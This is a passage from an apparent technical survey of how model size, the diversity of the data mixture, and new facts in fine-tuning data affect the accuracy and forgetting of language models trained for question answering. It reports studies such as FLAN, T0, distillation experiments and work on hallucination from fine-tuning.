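They then looked at how a small network fails to learn a rare task. They withheld the task for a set number of steps, up to at least 1,280, and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next one, as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept more of what they learned and built on it. Once a wide network has fitted the common tasks, their gradients become small and disturb the rest of the network less.

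The pattern also appeared in language models. Huang and colleagues pre-trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, into which they inserted artificial tasks, such as comparing pairs of arbitrary symbols, at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often happened to affect the same neurons as updates from the inserted task, whereas in the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from the two sources were almost perpendicular.

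These models learned from scratch, whereas a model being fine-tuned already has many useful features. Question-answering mixtures also often give their datasets equal shares, so no dataset is rare. But the rule also puts complex tasks at a disadvantage, because they need many features that each reduce the loss only a little. A small model could therefore fit a dataset that needs arithmetic, comparison and close reading less well than a simpler one with the same share.

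### The 40 tasks that may have filled FLAN

The best-known evidence for a capacity limit comes from Wei and colleagues, who instruction-tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on the same tasks. Accuracy on unseen kinds of task rose substantially in the two largest models and fell in the three smallest. They suggested, as one potential explanation, that learning roughly 40 tasks might fill a small model's entire capacity, while a larger model would have room left to apply what it had learned about following instructions. They did not test this explanation.

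Later results make it unlikely that 40 tasks use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. In the Flan experiment, T5-Base, which has about 220 million parameters, was still improving on MMLU at about 1,800 tasks. Other small models also improved.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, the model whose 3-billion-parameter version scored lower than the Cosmos QA expert in the previous section. Fine-tuning on 39 datasets improved accuracy on unseen kinds of task at both 3 and 11 billion parameters. Increasing the number of datasets to 49 and then 55 raised the 11-billion-parameter model's median score each time on all five unseen datasets in that comparison.

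In *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BART models with 139 and 406 million parameters on 40 dialogue tasks and tested them on six others, repeating this for three splits. Both models benefited from the mixture, but the larger one gained more. The two had scored about the same before this training, and their average scores on unseen tasks rose by 6.5 points in the smaller model and 13.3 in the larger.

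These studies differ from FLAN in several ways besides size, and any of the differences could explain the opposite results.

FLAN's models were decoder-only, so they read text from left to right and represented each word using only the words before it. T0, T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models, in which one part reads the whole input before another writes the answer, and they were pre-trained mainly to restore missing or damaged text. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) compared six combinations of architecture and pre-training at 5 to 11 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, decoder-only models pre-trained to predict the next word did best on unseen tasks. After fine-tuning on many tasks, models that were pre-trained to fill in masked words and could view the whole input did best,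 so FLAN's design was not the best one for a large mixture.

The wording of the instructions may also matter. Sanh and colleagues collected longer and more varied prompts than FLAN's. Training on an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one raised their median score on 8 of 11 unseen datasets, whereas extra templates had almost no effect in FLAN.

The studies differ in how close the training tasks were to the test tasks. Albalak and colleagues trained and tested only on dialogue tasks. The training mixture for T5-Base included many multiple-choice questions, the format MMLU uses. Wei and colleagues excluded from training every dataset of the same kind as the test.

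Before fine-tuning, the larger BART averaged only about 25% on the unseen classification tasks, so it could improve a lot by learning what an answer should look like. Fine-tuning could lower accuracy more in a model that already answers questions reasonably well.

Pre-training also differs among encoder-decoder models. *Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (2023) reports that a 775-million-parameter model beat the 3-billion-parameter T0 by 3 to 20 points on all five tests of whether one text follows from another. The smaller model had both a new form of pre-training and a larger fine-tuning mixture, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The result does show that a small model can still gain a lot from several dozen datasets.

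Zero-shot scores are also an unreliable measure for small models. When the 139-million-parameter BART had to choose the right reply in a dialogue, its accuracy ranged from 27.3% to 63% depending on how Albalak and colleagues worded the instruction. *CLASS-IT* (2025), which instruction-tuned very small models pre-trained on limited amounts of text, found clearer benefits when the models were then fine-tuned on specific tasks than in zero-shot tests. Zero-shot tests may therefore miss something useful that a small model has learned from a mixture.

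Performance dropped in FLAN's smaller models, possibly because fine-tuning damaged abilities they already had. The drop is therefore weak evidence for a limit on the number of tasks they can learn.

### Underfitting the source datasets

If small models leave useful patterns in their training data unlearned, then helping them fit the source datasets better should raise accuracy on both familiar and unseen data. Sultan, Sil and Florian (2022) tested this on question answering in *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?* They called the problem underfitting, which can come from too little capacity or poor training. Many researchers had instead assumed the problem was overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its source datasets that do not hold elsewhere.

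The experiments used the six source datasets of the MRQA competition and its six public target datasets. For each training method, six copies of BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters, were fine-tuned, each on a different set of five sources. Examples from smaller datasets were repeated so that every source supplied the same number, and the six results were averaged.

To improve the fit, they used distillation, training a student model, BERT-Base, on the predictions of a teacher, BERT-Large, which has 345 million parameters and had trained on the same sources. An ordinary training label marks one start and one end of the answer as right and every other word as equally wrong. The teacher gives every word a score, so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

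In a second version, Sultan and colleagues first trained the student on synthetic questions. They fine-tuned a question-writing model on each source and used it to generate 500,000 questions per source about Wikipedia passages. The questions needed no answers because the student was trained to match the teacher's predictions.

They compared distillation with three methods designed to limit overfitting:

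- Domain-adversarial training is the method that the 42Maru and Samsung team used in the MRQA competition to hide a question's source from the model.
- Episodic training combines part of the model with part of a weaker one trained on a different source, so that the model learns to cope with unfamiliar internal signals.
- Meta-learning holds back some sources at each step and favours updates that also help on those.

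The table gives average F1.

| Training method | Source datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.0 | 53.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | not reported | 53.5 |
| Meta-learning | not reported | 53.6 |
| Episodic training | not reported | 53.7 |
| Distillation | 76.4 | 56.2 |
| Distillation with synthetic questions | 77.2 | 57.6 |

Distillation with synthetic questions added 2.2 points on the source datasets and 4.5 on the unseen ones. It raised scores on all six unseen datasets, by amounts ranging from 1.5 points on RelEx, a set of questions about relations between entities, to 7.4 on DROP. The methods for limiting overfitting added at most 0.6 points on unseen data. Adding any of the three other methods to distillation lowered the unseen score slightly, to between 55.4 and 55.8.

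One corrected mistake shows the kind of pattern that ordinary training missed. In a film summary, a doctor gives a patient an overdose of insulin, and the question is who overdoses. The ordinarily trained model answered "the doctor", while the student correctly answered "the patient". Models need this kind of reading in any dataset, so learning it from the source datasets helps on others.

The larger gain on unseen data does not by itself mean that distillation made the model more robust, because in the earlier comparison of SQuAD models, an ordinary gain on familiar data also came with a larger gain on some unfamiliar data. Both scores still went up, so a developer would not have to trade one for the other.

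The BERT-Large teacher scored 77.3 on the source datasets, and the BERT-Base student scored 77.2 with less than a third as many parameters. BERT-Base therefore had enough capacity to fit the sources almost as well as BERT-Large, but ordinary fine-tuning had failed to find that solution and scored 75.0. A team that saw only that score might have concluded that it needed a bigger model.

Two features of the experiment make it harder to tell how much of the gain came from the teacher. Every model trained for at most two epochs, and all six ordinary models scored best after the second, so they might have improved with more training. The synthetic questions also gave the best students far more training than the ordinary models. Sultan and colleagues did not compare mixtures with single sources, so they did not test whether variety causes underfitting. In the experiment with separate adapters,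 mixing the same six sources helped a RoBERTa-Base model of similar size on every one of them, so a model of this size can apparently learn six extractive datasets together without doing worse on any of them.

### More varied generated questions

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied the diversity of the training data directly and compared models of different sizes. They had GPT-4o write new questions about the documents in NarrativeQA. The most diverse of their seven training sets contained only these new questions, and the others replaced increasing numbers of them with paraphrases of other questions. They measured diversity as the share of five-word sequences that were unique, so sets with less repeated wording counted as more diverse.

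Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion) on sets with 5 to 25 questions per document, then measured the loss on real NarrativeQA questions. GPT-2 got worse as diversity rose, while Llama 3.2 improved at first and then got worse. The researchers think the smaller model already struggled with long passages and that more varied questions made the data even harder to fit.

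This matches the underfitting explanation, but the evidence is shaky. Zhu and colleagues report that loss fell as diversity rose in their main experiment, which also included an 8-billion-parameter model, and they mention no exception for the smallest model. In an appendix on a further experiment, they report that the 124-million-parameter model did better with more diversity and the 8-billion-parameter model did worse. Model size may matter, but these results don't establish whether smaller or larger models benefit more from diversity.

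The effects of greater diversity and of using generated data are also easy to confuse in this study. GPT-4o generated all seven sets, so comparing them with each other holds the origin of the questions constant, but comparing any of them with real data does not. Models trained on real questions always did better than those trained on the same number of generated ones, however diverse. When Zhu and colleagues replaced just 10% of the real questions with generated ones, keeping the total at 22,040, the loss rose.

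A developer who adds generated questions to make a mixture more varied could therefore see accuracy fall because the questions are generated, and wrongly blame diversity. The effect of generated questions also depends on how much real data there is. When there were only 2,204 real questions to start with, adding generated ones helped, though the 1-billion-parameter model performed worse once they made up about 80% of the total. In these runs, less diverse additions worked better, particularly for that model.

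Among the seven generated sets, the more diverse ones tended to have longer answers and a distribution somewhat further from that of the real questions, so even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of diversity. The diversity was also among questions within one dataset, which differ much less than, say, trivia and contracts do.

### Whether longer training removes the cost

Zhu and colleagues trained every model for three epochs, and a harder training set may need more epochs. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this in *Facts in Stats*, using small transformers that they pre-trained from scratch on artificial text. The text contained 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, placed inside sentences generated from ten templates. At 10% diversity, each fact appeared in one template during training, and at 90% it appeared in nine. Each fact appeared about the same number of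 times at every level of diversity. They tested whether the model could complete a fact in a template where that fact had never appeared, much as a question-answering model must recognise a familiar question in new wording.

More diverse data slowed learning, and the best level of diversity depended on when training stopped:

- After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the highest accuracy on new combinations.
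- By 4,000 steps, the models with highly diverse data were catching up.
- By 16,000 steps, they had overtaken the models with little diversity.

Models trained with very little diversity usually did not recover, although they recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar templates. The exception was text where the facts were always in the same positions, which made them easier to find. High diversity would have looked harmful in a study that stopped at 3,000 steps but helpful in one that stopped at 16,000.

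The same models eventually learned the diverse data, so the slowdown was not due to limited capacity. Behnia and colleagues traced it to the network's last layer, which turns its internal representation into a choice of word. When they copied this layer from a well-trained model and kept it fixed, the models learned at about the same speed however diverse the data was. They found the same overall pattern in transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers, and the deeper ones learned faster. A small model may therefore need more steps than a large one before varied data helps, so training both for the same number of steps can make diversity look worse for the small one.

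Longer training does not fix the poorer fit when a model is too small to fit the whole mixture. The one-parameter model stays at a loss of 1 on each task however long it trains, and the narrow networks of Huang and colleagues did not improve with ten times as many steps. The larger question-answering mixture of UnifiedQA-v2 falls somewhere in between. Khashabi and colleagues trained longer on it, but T5-Small still lost accuracy on MCTest.

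The loss on the source datasets roughly indicates which case applies. If it is still falling when training ends, a longer run may help, as long as accuracy on new examples is also still rising. If it has levelled off well above the loss of a larger model trained on the same mixture, distillation is worth trying before a bigger model, since it closed almost the entire gap for BERT-Base. Huang and colleagues also suggest giving a neglected task a larger share of the mixture, which may take less compute than adding parameters. If the model has no spare capacity, though, the larger share would worsen performance on the other tasks.

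## What fine-tuning on novel data does to existing abilities

A varied mixture nearly always contains something new to the model, and fitting new material can lower accuracy on questions the model could already answer. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and it may be why instruction tuning made FLAN's smaller models worse at unseen tasks. Training data can be new in three ways:

- A fact is new if the model fails to give the right answer however the question is put. Most models could not name the county that contains a particular hamlet, for example.
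- A format or task is new if the model has had no practice at producing that kind of answer, even if it has the knowledge, as with yes/no questions for UnifiedQA without BoolQ.
- A subject is new if texts about it were rare in pre-training, so that its vocabulary and style are unfamiliar as well as its facts.

A dataset can be new to a model in one way and familiar in others. For example, yes/no questions about famous people contain few new facts, but their format is new to a model trained only to copy answers from passages.

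### How learning one answer disturbs another

A training example changes a model more when the model predicts it badly. With the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the upward push on that token's score is 1 − p. This is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%. A new fact may contain only one or two badly predicted tokens, in the answer itself. A new format puts them at the start of every answer, and text on a new subject contains them throughout.

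The changes affect other questions because questions share parameters. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, Norway and Chile. Its score for Norway is the sum of two parameters, one shared by all "Where is ...?" questions and one specific to the town, and the probability of "Norway" is 1 / (1 + e^−score). The numbers and the port of Puerto Almar are invented.

1. The shared parameter is 0.5 and the one for Bergen is 2.5, so Bergen's score is 3 and the model gives "Norway" a probability of 95%.
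2. Puerto Almar, in Chile, is new to the model. Its own parameter is 0, so its score is 0.5 and the model gives "Norway" 62%.
3. To give "Chile" 95%, the model needs a score of −3 for the port. Both parameters contribute equally, so training lowers each by 1.75.
4. The shared parameter is now −1.25. Bergen's score falls to 1.25, and the probability of "Norway" falls to 78%.

If the model had already learned the port, its score would have started at about −3 and the first push would have been about 13 times smaller.

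The damage also depends on the rest of the mixture. Questions about Norwegian towns would push the shared parameter back up, so the port's own parameter would make most of the change. Extra parameters would also reduce the damage. If ten parameters were specific to the port instead of one, the shared parameter would fall by only 0.32 and Bergen would stay at 94%. This is the usual reason for expecting larger models to forget less.

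### New facts and errors on old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects closed-book question answering. They used Google's PaLM 2-S model and questions built from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To check which facts the model knew before fine-tuning, they gave it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

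| Group | Criterion | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | the most likely answer is right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | it is right with some of the sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | it is never right, but some sampled answers are | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer is right | 36% |

One experiment varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping the set's size fixed. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

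The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs the model had fitted everything, and training sets with unknown facts gave lower accuracy than the same sets without them, with a gap that grew with the share of unknown facts.

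Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern by fitting a straight-line formula to the results after every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has fitted so far, each divided by the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set is unknown, fitting all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points under the formula. Measured accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0 at the best stopping point to 38.8 after 50 epochs.

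The harm also extended to kinds of fact not in the training data. On seven such relations, the coefficients were 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places could cause mistakes about who founded a company.

The formula describes accuracy on the whole test set, which includes unknown facts. The fine-tuned models almost never got those right, so nearly all the lost accuracy must come from facts the model knew before fine-tuning. Another experiment measured this directly by training on one group of facts at a time.

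| Fine-tuned only on | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, best stopping point | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known test questions wrong. Training on "maybe known" facts gave better overall accuracy than training on highly known facts, mainly because the model improved on other facts that it knew unreliably.

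Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" avoided most of the harm. With half the training set relabelled this way, the model answered only 56% to 59% of questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% from the best stopping point to 50 epochs.

Gekhman and colleagues used only PaLM 2-S, the middle of five model sizes, partly because sorting the facts took more than 15 million model runs. Their training set contained only one kind of task. They note that stopping early may work less well with many tasks that peak at different times, which is the problem that mSFT is designed to solve.

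### Which new facts do most harm

It is hard to be sure what a model's pre-training data contained, so Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of these people through additional pre-training, then used half of the 2,000 as known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. They left the remaining 1,000 people out of the additional pre-training, so those details stayed unknown to the model.

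They fine-tuned their baseline model only on questions about known people. In each of four variants, they replaced the questions on one attribute with questions about unknown people and left the other three attributes unchanged. They tested the models on people learned about in pre-training and on real questions from the collection Gekhman and colleagues used.

| Attribute with unknown people | Accuracy on that attribute, baseline | Accuracy on that attribute, variant | Real questions, variant (baseline 19.9) |
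|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Subject of study | 51.9 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the affected attribute roughly halved, while accuracy on the other three fell by at most 3.2 points, probably because the training set still included known people for those three. Accuracy on the real questions, which had no such examples in the training set, fell more in relative terms.

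Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown people within one attribute. Accuracy fell slowly at first when they kept the remaining known people in training, but quickly when they removed the known people, even if there were few unknown ones. New facts therefore seem to do more harm when every training fact about an attribute is new than when the same number are mixed with familiar facts. If this also holds for mixtures of datasets, adding a small dataset on a topic entirely new to the model could be riskier than its size suggests.

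The damage spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. In a set of reasoning questions, training on unknown people lowered accuracy by 16.6% on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues connect this to attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question.

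They also found a partial remedy, which was to train a model almost entirely on questions about unknown people and save a few about known people for the end. When the saved questions made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Shuffling the same questions throughout training worked less well.

### Lost answers and lost knowledge

The known people in that final stage were different from the people in the test, so the model could not have relearned the missing answers from the added questions. Some of the knowledge must still have been in its parameters.

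Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied how long knowledge from pre-training lasts. They pre-trained small transformers on an artificial language with several levels of grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but their ability to interpret those rules in the input declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A transformer pre-trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

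The time until the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The time until the internal representations changed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would double the time for the output and quadruple it for the representations.

The fine-tuning text contained nothing new, so these models lost abilities because the data no longer required them. A question-answering model fine-tuned on a narrow mixture of tasks could lose abilities for the same reason. A fall in accuracy after a short fine-tuning run may also overstate the permanent loss.

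### Model size and a little pre-training data

The clearest evidence that small models forget more comes from fine-tuning on ordinary text rather than question answering. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pre-trained five GPT-2-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They then fine-tuned the models on one of twelve kinds of text at a time, such as legal opinions, emails or mathematics problems, and measured how much the loss on the original web text rose. They made 1,500 runs in total.

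Models fine-tuned without any web text could get much worse at what they had learned in pre-training, especially the smaller models. Small models lost up to 80% of their pre-training progress when the new text came from scientific papers. Making web text just 1% of the fine-tuning data, about 600,000 tokens in one example, largely prevented this and hardly affected how well the models learned the new text. When the web text had very little variety, the model overfitted it and the protection weakened.

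Bethune and colleagues fitted this formula separately to each kind of text:

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fine-tuning tokens and p the share of web text in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. At the fitted values of α, doubling the model's size cuts the first term by between 20% and 43%. Setting p to 1% has the same effect in the formula as multiplying N by 1 + 0.01 × B. That factor is about 92 for mathematics problems, which differ greatly from web text, and about 4 for Wikipedia, which resembles it. Adding a little web text can therefore reduce the first term much more than doubling the model's size does, especially when the fine-tuning data are unlike web text.

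Bethune and colleagues hypothesise that small models forget more because their capacity is limited. Their larger models had also trained on more text, so size was not the only difference. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly by pre-training models of different sizes on English until all had the same loss, then fine-tuning them on Spanish. The larger models forgot less English.

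They also held size constant at 6 million parameters and varied the amount of pre-training. Models pre-trained for longer forgot more, which fits the idea that they had less spare capacity. Even with a penalty for forgetting, a model pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without that loss. Size therefore matters partly because it affects how much spare capacity is left after pre-training. As in the earlier study, protecting old abilities with familiar data had a larger effect than model size.

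Most developers who fine-tune a published model don't have its pre-training data. Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model can be used instead to reduce forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on MMLU and two other sets of multiple-choice questions. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on its own generated text almost eliminated forgetting. Simply training on another developer's pre-training data caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because that text was also new to the model.

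### Studies of larger, published models

Two studies of existing models measured forgetting with benchmark questions and reached different conclusions about size. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they started from, question by question, because an average can hide forgetting. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the share of questions that went from right to wrong may be 18%, and the share that went from wrong to right 8%. With four options, guessing would account for about 2 points of each, so the corrected figures would be 16% and 6%.

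Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. The same was true of instruction-tuned models that then trained briefly on step-by-step reasoning examples. With large amounts of reasoning data, no single factor, including size, explained the results. Models trained on a mix of subjects forgot less than models trained mainly on code, which is some evidence that variety protects existing abilities. However, the code models tended to answer in the wrong form, such as giving a number instead of an option's letter. Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study of repeated fine-tuning in which forgetting grew with model size.

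Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much ability it lost. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures of data that were partly legal or medical, and measured the percentage change from each original model on 28 benchmarks. Small and medium-sized models lost the most in mathematics, and smaller models became worse at citing the right source, but other abilities, such as answering in several languages, showed no such pattern. The model's family mattered more than its size, and after instruction tuning on the legal mixture, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% for Gemma and 4.3% for Llama but stayed stable for Qwen. Answering questions from a passage, tested with HotpotQA and BoolQ, changed little in any family.

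Replacing the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data from Tülu 3 did not consistently reduce forgetting, so a broader mixture is not a reliable substitute for the model's own pre-training data.

| Study | Models | Fine-tuned on | Measure of forgetting | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, one design | text of one kind | rise in loss on web text | smaller models forget more |
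| Marek and colleagues | small models with equal pre-training loss | Spanish or mathematical text | rise in loss on earlier text | smaller models forget more |
| Harmon and colleagues | published models of several families | instructions, code or reasoning | questions right before and wrong after | smaller models forget more after instruction tuning |
| Thede and colleagues | published models, 4 to 80 billion parameters | legal or medical mixtures | percentage change on 28 benchmarks | no consistent effect |

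Differences in scoring don't readily explain the disagreement over whether small models forget more. Harmon and colleagues count lost questions as a share of all questions, so a model that knew few answers can lose only a few. On four-option questions, after allowing for guessing, 40% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 20% of the answers, and 80% accuracy to about 73%. This measure should make small models appear to forget less, yet they still forgot more. CapTrack uses percentage changes, which make the same loss look larger for a weaker model. A 2-point loss is 10% for a model that scored 20 and 2.5% for one that scored 80. Small models should therefore look worse in CapTrack, but they often did not.

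The studies differed more in their starting models. Harmon and colleagues found the clearest effect of size when they turned base models into instruction-tuned ones, whereas Thede and colleagues started with models that were already instruction-tuned. When Harmon and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models heavy further training, they also found no clear effect of size. CapTrack counts changes such as shorter replies as forgetting, and these may have little to do with capacity. Its smallest model is also about three times the size of the largest one Bethune and colleagues tested, and may have had enough capacity for 60,000 new examples.

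### Familiar material and early exposure

Whatever a model's size, the data it has already seen affects how well it retains what it learns later. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B on chemistry text and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction tuning. They used the original base model's loss on each example to measure how familiar that example was.

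The model forgot less on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot these familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. The pattern also held within individual source datasets, so differences between subjects such as mathematics and chat don't fully explain it. But Feng and colleagues did not control what the base model had seen, and familiar examples could differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

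To test the cause directly, they pre-trained smaller models, with 135 million parameters, on web text with or without some music text mixed in. All the models then trained on the music text until they stopped improving, and finally on chemistry text. Before the chemistry training, the models did about equally well on music, but afterwards those pre-trained with music text retained more of that ability.

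Feng and colleagues also limited training on the music text to one pass in total and varied how much of that pass took place during pre-training. Saving all of it for the dedicated stage gave the best immediate results, while moving some into pre-training gave better retention.

They explain the benefit with a simplified linear network:

1. Early exposure lets the network develop features used only for the new subject.
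2. Without it, those features stay at zero, and later training can fit the subject only by altering features that other subjects also use.
3. Further fine-tuning on something else changes the shared features again and undoes some of what the model learned, but leaves the specialised features alone because its data don't activate them.

This resembles the Norway example, in which the model forgot less when it had more parameters specific to the new port. The benefit also appeared at 1 billion parameters when the early data was music or a modern instruction mixture, but it was not clear for FLAN's instruction data.

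This suggests including some of a question-answering system's fine-tuning data in pre-training, as K2-Horizon's developers did. Only teams that pre-train their own models can do this.

### Do smaller models lose more?

Among models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters, there is good evidence that smaller ones forget more when fine-tuned on new kinds of text, provided that nothing in the training mixture protects their old abilities. Larger base models show the same tendency when they are instruction-tuned. There is little evidence that smaller models generally forget more when models that are already instruction-tuned are trained further.

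For fine-tuning on new facts in question answering, the influence of model size remains a hypothesis. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model size. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but they did so to check that the effect recurred, and the models came from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Comparing model sizes on the same dataset is also complicated because whether a fact is new depends on the model, and a small model usually knows fewer facts. Suppose 20% of a training set is unknown to a large model and 60% to a small one. If the coefficient that Gekhman and colleagues measured applied to both, fitting all the unknown facts would lower the large model's accuracy by about 1.7 points and the small one's by about 5, even though each new fact did the same damage to both.

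To separate these explanations, a study would have to sort the facts into known and unknown for each model, give every model the same share of unknown facts, and train them all until they fitted the data equally well. It could then compare how many previously known answers each model lost. None of these studies did this for question answering. If the losses were equal, a developer with a small model could avoid much of the harm by filtering the mixture to suit that model, without needing a larger one.
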